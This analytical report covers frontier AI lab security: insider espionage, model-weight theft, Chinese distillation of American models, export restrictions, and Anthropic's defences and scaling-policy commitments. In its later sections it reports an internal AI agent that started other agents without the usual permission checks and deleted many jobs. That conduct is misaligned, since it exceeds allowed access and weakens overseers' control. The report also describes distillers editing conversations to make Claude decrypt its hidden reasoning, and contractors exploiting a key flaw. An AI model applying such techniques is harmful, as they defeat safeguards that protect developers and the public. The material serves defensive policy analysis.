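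In separate testimony to the same committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, divided the danger to labs into hacking, insiders and distillation. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* uses Ding as its example of an insider. Feith asked what government and industry had learned from the case and what they had changed since. He wanted labs to pay attention to privileged access, unusual activity and undisclosed outside affiliations, while protecting civil liberties.

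Two of those three would have applied directly to Ding, who had two undisclosed companies and a year of unusual uploads. But Feith also relied on the jury's finding of economic espionage, which no longer stands.

These witnesses know how intelligence services choose their targets, and they are right that a service that wants American technology would be careless to ignore the labs. Yet the published accounts of their testimony contain no new case of a spy inside one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the former officials know of secret cases or are extrapolating from decades of spying on military contractors.

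### Proof of espionage, and what does not count as proof

Ding was convicted on evidence of his conduct. He copied files he had no right to keep, hid two companies from his employer, signed a false statement, and had a colleague scan his badge. His Chinese nationality added nothing to the proof of theft, which would have been just as strong against a British or American engineer who did the same things. Even his application to a state programme was not enough to prove espionage.

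In April 2025 Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would have left the case alone if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial. Law360 also reports that in June 2026 he rejected the defence's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

Suspecting people because of where they or their relatives come from would also be a bad way to find spies. Suppose a lab employs 200 Chinese citizens and one of them works for an intelligence service, a higher rate than any public evidence supports. Treating them all as suspects would be wrong 199 times out of 200, and it would miss Levandowski and anyone else the lab never thought to watch. The Chinese government can put pressure on people through relatives in China, but being vulnerable to that pressure is not wrongdoing.

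*US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a House Select Committee on China hearing on 25 June argued that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures. These positions are compatible, because a government can consider the threat serious and still insist on evidence about each person.

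Ding's espionage counts also depended on the difference between a Chinese company and the Chinese state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that prosecutors had tied him to technology companies, which left a gap in the case. That gap is decisive in a criminal court but matters less to a lab estimating its losses, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Officials could in principle obtain a stolen document from a company long after an employee took it for his own profit.

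### Why no known theft of weights proves little

The *International AI Safety Report* stated that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. The published accounts of the summer's testimony to Congress do not describe any theft since then.

Some weights have leaked, however. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024, a compressed version of an older model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a lab. The public found out because the leakers published the weights, which a spy would not do.

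Ding, too, was discovered partly because he was careless. He uploaded files from China to a personal account, promoted his company at a public conference while still working at Google, and had a colleague help him in front of a security camera. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, he went unnoticed for 19 months. An employee who stopped after the first year, stayed in the job and founded no company might never have attracted attention.

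The public learns of a theft only if the victim notices it and then reports it or someone leaks the news. A trial also requires a suspect the police can reach, and Ding was one day from leaving the country. OpenAI's forum breach stayed private for more than a year because the company chose not to disclose it. Known cases therefore give only a minimum count of thefts, and they over-represent thieves who made mistakes.

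The absence of public cases is weak evidence about how many thefts have happened. If each of n thefts independently has a chance r of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is (1 − r)^n.

| Thefts that have happened | If 50% become public | If 10% become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

If half of all thefts became public, hearing of none would almost rule out that ten had happened. But if only one in ten did, three thefts would quite likely all stay secret, and someone who had put a 20 percent chance on a single theft having happened should lower it to about 18 percent after hearing of none.

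Nobody knows the value of r, and it surely depends on the thief. A start-up that sold a service based on a stolen model would risk someone recognizing the model from its outputs, a risk that an intelligence service would avoid by keeping its copy to itself. The delay before discovery also matters. If thefts typically took as long to discover as Ding's did, one in the summer of 2025 would come to light only in early 2027.

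Feith compares the danger facing AI labs to spying on the American atomic bomb project, a case that suggests how long it can take for a theft to become public. Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the war but did not confess until 1950, after the first Soviet test. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who also passed secrets from Los Alamos, was never charged, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s. In 1948, newspapers had reported no confirmed theft of the bomb's design. The comparison also has a limit that applies to AI, because the Soviet Union still needed four years and a huge industrial effort to turn what it had learned by 1945 into a weapon.

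None of this is evidence that China has stolen a frontier model. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were still working hard to collect Claude's answers in the summer of 2026, which is a modest reason to doubt that China's commercial labs have stolen one, since they would have had much less reason to collect answers if they had a copy of the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model to itself and let Chinese companies go on paying resellers.

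## What happens to Chinese developers when access is restricted

During 2026, American companies made their models harder to distil, and in November the US Commerce Department began limiting how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. If Chinese developers depend heavily on answers from American models or on American chips, these restrictions should slow them down, and early reports suggest that they have. But the two restrictions overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

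### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Reuters reported on 26 November that the company had not yet released it (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on more effective safeguards against distillation. After that delay, Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

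Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put the release of Kimi K4 around mid-2027. Safeguards against distillation have also slowed its work, according to a person cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot has responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

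All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies. They may well know the schedules, but blaming Washington is also a convenient excuse for a late model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures, though its sources may overlap with Reuters'.

The delay so far, from November to the end of December, is also only about a month, and the safeguards caused just part of it. Large training runs often finish late for ordinary reasons, and GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Z.ai released in its place.

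The longer delays are forecasts, and they depend mainly on chips. Moonshot's estimate of a year or more assumes a complete loss of overseas computing power, so it is little help in judging the value of American models' answers. Moonshot also still has American models to copy, so its slowdown reflects the effect of switching to other models to copy from. Losing all of them could slow it more.

### How far behind Chinese models are

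Like Raschka, most evaluators express the gap as the number of months since a leading model first reached the same score. The score usually combines results from many tests, as in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it solves the task about 91 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

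The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a similar comparison for hacking skills, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes. The main estimates are:

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, overall | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | Early 2026 | 4 months on average |
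| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | Spring 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, overall | December 2026 | 3 months |

The seven-month average, still cited in mid-2026, comes from Epoch AI's data up to December 2025. The lag has probably shrunk since then, though the rows compare different things, and open-weight models are only a rough stand-in for Chinese ones. UK AISI's two figures are the best evidence of a change, because the same institute measured the same kind of skill both times.

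Any single estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, a score of 145.3, with a plausible range from 139.8 to 153.2. The low end is below the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, and the high end is above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The estimate is therefore consistent with anything from no lag to a lag of eight months or more.

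Other measures give the gap as a percentage. Chinese models trailed US models by an average of 10 to 15 percent over a year, then by 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent by April.

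The testing firm Artificial Analysis found the opposite trend. On its index, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind in January and 18 points behind on 8 December, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Some of the increase came from a new version of the index, which gives 60 percent of its weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex tasks for agents. But in a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

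CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 help explain why these measures disagree:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
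| Building attacks on a browser (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

When every model scores above 90 percent on a test, a better model can lead by only a few points. The public questions may also have been in a model's training data, which would raise its score without making it more capable. Models that differ greatly on harder work will therefore have nearly the same average score on easy public tests.

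Developers can also choose which test results to publish. On the 35 tests that Moonshot reported, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Analysts thought at the time that K3 could narrow the American lead to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). British and American government testers then found K3 far behind on hacking.

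An 18-point gap and a three-month lag can both be correct, because American models can gain many points in three months. If the restrictions hold, the lag may grow again, to as much as nine months according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That would undo most of the narrowing since 2025.

### Whether distillation closed the gap

AsiaOne reported that a US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November leaned towards the official's view, finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report also found that American firms were helping to supply training data to Chinese developers,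 which better API safeguards would not stop.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Suppose distillation accounts for 40 percent of the narrowing, and engineering, algorithms, data and model design for 15 percent each. Distillation would then be the largest cause but explain less than half of the narrowing. The causes may not divide into separate shares, because answers from American models help a lab more if it has good engineers and enough chips to train on them.

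Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a model's performance. The US government says Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were decisive for its development. K3 is also one of the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If all this is right, Moonshot had better training data, more computing power and a bigger model, and K3's high scores don't show which mattered most.

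If the official is right that distillation is the main cause, Chinese models should be weakest at skills their developers could not easily copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3 fits this pattern. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so answers on that subject would be scarce in any data taken from Claude. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment found that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

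But the results for GLM-5.2 fit the argument less well. CAISI judged it about six months behind in overall ability but only four months behind in hacking, although hacking should have been harder to copy. It scored a little over half as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, and compared about as badly with GPT-5.5 on PortBench, a test of ordinary programming, which is one of the skills Chinese labs have worked hardest to extract. The evidence is mixed, because GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on ExploitBench than on PortBench when compared with Claude Opus 4.8. Chinese models may do worse on difficult, unfamiliar tasks whether or not American companies block the answers.

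This test also can't prove whether a lab depends on distillation. Anthropic reported that distillation could make a student model better at hacking even when the exchanges contained little about it. If so, a lab could improve in a blocked skill without making the progress by itself. A lab with a weak result may have cared more about selling coding tools than about hacking.

### Progress after access ends

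Measuring how much developers slow down after losing access would be more informative. They would keep what their models had already learned, so the first model released after a cutoff might show little of the effect, and the second and third would be better evidence.

Comparing the two delayed companies could help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the chip rule. Moonshot rents overseas computing power to train its models, while Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If losing answers from American models matters most, both should slow down by similar amounts, but if chips matter most, Moonshot should slow down much more.

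The comparison would still be rough, because it covers only two companies and Z.ai also expects the chip rule to delay its next model. Because Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models, the comparison would also understate the harm of a full cutoff. Neither company has released its next flagship model, so a result is unlikely before 2027.

The gap between Chinese and American models is an incomplete measure of the restrictions' effect, because it also widens when American labs speed up. Most of the recent widening on Artificial Analysis' index came from American gains, which may have causes unrelated to China, such as labs using AI for more of their own research. Huxiu notes that the share of research and development led by Claude at Anthropic rose from less than 1 percent to 26 percent during 2026. Testing Chinese models over time on a fixed set of tasks, with questions that stay private,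 would show whether their progress had slowed.

### What chip limits do to the value of stolen weights

Someone who steals a model needs computing power both to run it and to improve it. Running it takes fairly little, as AMD showed when it ran Kimi K3 on eight data-centre chips.

A model with 3 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 3 terabytes. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them could hold the file. A couple of standard eight-chip servers would also leave room for the model's working memory. Export controls are unlikely to keep a government from getting that many chips.

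Improving the model takes far more. Suppose a thief has 750 Nvidia H100 chips, about the most that Cornelißen says an overseas data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a US licence. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time for a training run is:

time = total operations / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second)

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it marks as speculative, and that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴. On the thief's chips, that means:

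| Task | Operations | Time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model like GPT-5 from scratch | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Train a stolen copy further, with a tenth of that computing power | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| Train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking from scratch | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |

A thief with these chips could run the stolen model immediately, even though training it on them would have taken too long to be useful. A major upgrade would take most of a year, and American developers would keep releasing new models during that time. A lighter upgrade, such as removing the safeguards or teaching the model a narrow skill, would take much less time.

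Chip limits reduce what a thief can do with stolen model weights, but they also make the weights more attractive to steal because they make it harder to train a model from scratch.

A chip shortage limits a thief more if it wants to use the stolen model widely. The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). If both countries ran the same model on all their chips, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one. The shortage would limit a company serving millions of customers, or a lab running thousands of automated researchers in parallel, far more than it would limit an intelligence service.

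A stolen model might let a Chinese company do more with scarce chips. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' tests at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08, Huxiu reports. Prices also include profit margins and discounts, so they only roughly indicate how much computing each model uses. But if much of the price difference comes from computing, a Chinese company running a stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Sol could complete more tasks on the same chips and get better results.

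Restricting API access also makes stealing a model more valuable, because no provider can cut off a thief who distils from a stolen copy. If a lab stops sending requests, Anthropic and OpenAI cannot tell from their traffic logs whether it has given up copying or found another source.

### Whether restriction speeds up independent work

Opponents of restriction argue that it pushes Chinese companies to become self-sufficient sooner, and there are some signs of this. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, and it says the new design lets a model with 750 billion weights match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China also has many capable labs. A good idea at one of them could therefore help many others.

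Losing access might also force labs to do research they had neglected while they could buy answers cheaply. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who warned about dependence on distillation also thought it could stifle original work.

But more independent work does not necessarily mean faster progress. GLM-5.4 was still 23 points behind the leading American model on Artificial Analysis' index. Engineers who adapt training software to Chinese chips cannot spend that time on new methods, and a lab that has to produce its own training data ties up chips it could have used for something else. Before the restrictions, Chinese labs could do their own research and also buy answers from American models. Losing those answers will probably slow them for at least the next few model releases.

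The objection is more convincing over the long term, especially for chips. If losing Nvidia's products gives Chinese chipmakers enough customers and practice to become competitive, the United States will have permanently given up its influence over China's chip supply. Blocking distillation has a different effect, because the main substitute for American models' answers is large-scale reinforcement learning, which the strongest Chinese labs already do and which takes a lot of computing power. Labs that can't distill therefore need more chips, so the two restrictions together are harder to work around than either would be alone.

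Chinese companies have found ways around earlier limits. Just Security lists stockpiling, smuggling, front companies and renting chips in third countries, and treats distillation as another adaptation to the chip controls. Moonshot's search for computing power in Europe and its switch to other American models are similar workarounds. If those options close too, some developers, or the state on their behalf, will have more reason to try to steal weights or recruit insiders. No public evidence shows that any of them has done so in response to the new restrictions, but a successful theft would be much harder to detect than a late product release.

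## How labs weigh security against openness, speed and trust

American labs chose the safeguards that appear to have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. These safeguards reduce sales, create extra work for honest customers and slow research. The labs' policies also show which thieves they have decided not to plan for. Anthropic publishes far more about its security than its rivals do, so most of what outsiders know is about Anthropic.

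### Who gets an account

The bluntest restriction is geographical. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on sales in China to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The ban keeps out companies that comply with it, but others can still buy access through proxy resellers.

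Identity checks make it more expensive for resellers to obtain accounts. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to show a government identity document before they use some of its most advanced models, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A reseller replacing 1,000 banned accounts at once would need documents from 1,000 people, and buying or borrowing those costs more than making up email addresses. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers most often used to set up false accounts. Students and new companies, who often have little paperwork, now have to prove more about themselves.

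Anthropic uses classifiers, models that sort requests into types, to find the accounts that get through. Some classifiers look for patterns typical of distillation, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. Other tools look for accounts that act together. Anthropic shares technical clues with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, so a network that one company exposes may have trouble moving to another. These methods work less well against labs that relay their own customers' questions.

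Spotting a pattern over several weeks also requires a record of past requests, which some customers don't want anyone to keep. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, explains that the company offered many customers "zero data retention" to reassure them about sensitive information, but that offering it to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. Anthropic has prioritised detection for its strongest models by requiring customers of Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the matching Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention unless it expressly authorises an exception, according to its *Release notes*. A hospital or law firm that can't accept this and doesn't get an exception has to use a weaker model or another company's.

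A lab can also withhold its best model from general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a small group of security partners in April 2026. In June it released Fable 5, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Fable 5 passes questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It also declines requests connected with distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

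When a model has few customers, their use is easy to monitor, but a supplier can accidentally give more people access. In spring 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors did not take any model weights.

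### Hiding the reasoning

In early 2025, any API customer could read the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the summaries are meant to prevent misuse. Customers still pay for the full reasoning, not just the summary.

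With Fable 5, Anthropic extended this to the remarks a model makes between tool calls, which also reveal how it works. A smaller model replaces any remark of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document, describes how Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on transcripts from its service. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

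For that test, Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the distiller collected at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and the student model improved on high-risk tasks. The transcript threshold may overstate how well the defence works, since Huang and colleagues changed a large model's behaviour with only about half as many answers.

### Preserved thinking, step by step

Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a weakness in the encryption by making Claude turn its hidden reasoning back into text. Anthropic's main response is a rule it calls preserved thinking.

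The rule depends on how API conversations work. Each time a customer's software sends a new message, it also resends the conversation so far. That includes the system prompt (the standing instructions), the list of tools Claude may use, the earlier messages, and the encrypted "thinking blocks" that hold Claude's reasoning. Claude can read these blocks and continue from them, but the customer can't read them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that comes before a block.

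Under the new rule, a conversation goes as follows:

1. Claude replies, and the API ties the new thinking block to everything that came before it.
2. The customer's software sends the conversation back with its next message.
3. The API checks whether the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are unchanged.
4. If they are, Claude can use its earlier reasoning. If they aren't, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the affected blocks and lets Claude answer without them.

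Anthropic started with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse connected with distillation, and then covered everyone who uses its two newest models:

| Models | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Accounts created since |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Rule applies | Rule applies |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Rule doesn't apply | Rule applies |

The rule also covers accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds carry some of the resellers' traffic. But a reseller with old accounts can still edit conversations with the four models in the second row, which probably makes those accounts more valuable.

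To stop customers from getting around the check, Anthropic ties each block to the customer's own account and any linked ones for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A banned distiller therefore can't open a new account and decode its saved transcripts there. Anthropic also restricts which models can read each other's blocks, so Opus 5.5, for example, can't read those from Fable 5.1. This makes it harder to transfer a strong model's reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards, as researchers managed to do between OpenAI's models.

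Honest developers edit conversations too. An agent that works for hours produces more text than the model can handle at once, so the developer's software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic expects this practice, called compaction, to be the most common reason customers have to change their software. Other developers insert reminders into earlier messages, or add and remove tools during a task. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, that anyone who deletes a password or personal data from a conversation must also delete every thinking block after the point where the deleted text first appeared. Claude then continues without that reasoning.

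Anthropic offers its own versions of compaction and tool changes, both still in beta. A customer who lets the API drop blocks instead may pay much more, because Claude can need many more output tokens. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything, but companies that built their own agents do.

A distiller can still train on Claude's visible answers, or rebuild plausible reasoning from the summaries, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-5.4 mini. But preserved thinking, unlike the altered outputs in earlier experiments, doesn't make answers worse for customers who leave their conversations unedited, so it is one of the less disruptive defences a provider can adopt.

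### Guarding against people who already have access

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its model weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, staff computers run only approved software, and privileged cloud logins expire after an hour. The network limits how fast data can leave and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even from users with valid credentials. Anthropic's October 2024 plan also described planting fake weights to bait thieves, searching its offices for listening devices, and giving researchers tools to work with a model without direct access to its weights.

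Protected hardware is less developed. Confidential computing allows only approved software to read the weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also wanted a tamper-resistant module for storing weights, which ranked eighth in importance. Early in 2026, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, but it then chose two other ambitious security projects.

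Each defence works against some insiders and not others:

| Defence | Insider it stops or hinders | Insider it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access to weights | Most staff and contractors, whatever their motive | A recruited or coerced person among the few who keep access |
| Approval by two people | Someone acting alone | Two people working together, or one with a plausible excuse and a busy colleague |
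| Limits on outbound data | Anyone sending weights over the network | Someone who carries out a drive, or who takes documents, as Ding did |
| Monitoring | A careless thief who copies in bulk or at odd hours | A patient one whose copying looks like work |
| Protected hardware | A data-centre technician or cloud engineer | An engineer who controls the approved software |
| Separation of projects | A planted hire, who reaches only one project | A senior manager who oversees several |
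| Vetting | A planted hire with a false history | An honest hire whom someone recruits or threatens later |

Securing the weights file does little to protect algorithmic insights, which a researcher can pass on from memory. Vetting staff and keeping projects separate help more, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

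Monitoring also has gaps. rud.is reports that an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged that employee's use of AI nor monitored it automatically. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. This was probably an accident, and nobody stole anything, but a thief who copied files from the same machines would have left no missing jobs to notice. Anthropic has since blocked that way of bypassing the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

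Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or other AI systems. This should make a patient insider easier to catch, but it also means that AI will read records of much of what researchers do at work.

### Which attackers each lab promises to resist

Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), are meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. They don't cover nation-state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer who knows nothing about espionage would meet that definition. The exclusion therefore covers the people best placed to take the weights, and read literally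 it could include some staff at cloud companies.

Before May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called the change a minor revision. The change took effect eight days before the company first applied ASL-3 to a model.

A larger change followed in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if the protections weren't ready in time.

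Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security at roughly SL4 is now only a recommendation, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. For the second kind, Anthropic also recommends controls strong enough to restrain every insider, including the chief executive. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

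The other four labs' commitments below come from frameworks they published in 2025, which they may since have revised.

| Lab and date | Attackers it plans to resist | State-backed insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criminals, activist hackers, corporate spies, insiders with little access | Excluded |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Malicious people inside and outside the company, with no RAND level | Not treated separately |
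| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons or hacking; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Covered only at SL4 |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and thieves, as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" | Not treated separately |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | Outside the promise |

Anthropic tells customers and governments plainly which attackers it can't stop. In August it added that no frontier developer can currently stop them, according to rud.is. This openness doesn't show that Anthropic is less secure than OpenAI or Meta, because a general promise to resist malicious insiders is easy to make and hard to check.

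Anthropic defends its retreat from firm commitments by arguing that if one lab paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reserved the right to adjust their safeguards according to what rivals do. The worry is reasonable, but every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will reach SL4. Anthropic promises to delay its work if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but that condition may never be met in a close race.

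### The price in speed and scrutiny

Anthropic has tried to find out how much extreme security would slow it down. In April 2026 it planned a very small simulation of its work on isolated networks, with a first phase due by 15 May. It then postponed the deadline to the end of September to concentrate on more basic improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to test the loss of productivity. It plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Anthropic hasn't said how large the loss was, and it left most physical security out of the trial.

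Security can also reduce outside scrutiny. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues point out that models in internal use face little testing or criticism from outsiders. When a lab hides a model's reasoning, an independent researcher checking whether the model plans to deceive its users can read only a summary.

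Secrecy about the defences has the same effect. In its August report, Anthropic blacked out the caveats on six of its ten controls for protecting model weights, without saying which six. Publishing the caveats would help thieves, but outsiders can't tell whether the controls work without them. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving regulators such details in confidence, including how many people can reach the weights. Anthropic has begun to embed independent evaluators in the company, which restores some scrutiny but also gives more people inside access.

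Strict security also makes a lab a less attractive employer. Thiergart doubted that leading engineers would agree to live beside a remote desert data centre. A researcher who dislikes searches, travel limits or constant monitoring can usually find a well-paid job at a lab with fewer rules.

### Vetting foreign-born staff

The main argument for vetting Chinese-born staff more strictly is that they could be coerced through relatives in China. A lab with only a few investigators might therefore want to ask more questions of someone whose parents live in Shanghai than of someone whose parents live in Ohio.

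Chinese intelligence has tried to recruit engineers at American companies. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, courted a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to get secrets about jet engines. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he received 20 years in prison. But the engineer helped the FBI catch Xu, which shows the value of keeping the trust of Chinese-born employees.

However, labs depend heavily on the people they would be screening. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures include researchers at universities, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Thiergart estimated that perhaps 70 percent of xAI's technical staff were East Asian, but this was an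 informal impression of ethnicity, not a measure of citizenship. Even so, a lab that lost many of these employees would struggle to replace them, and Chinese labs would gain experienced recruits.

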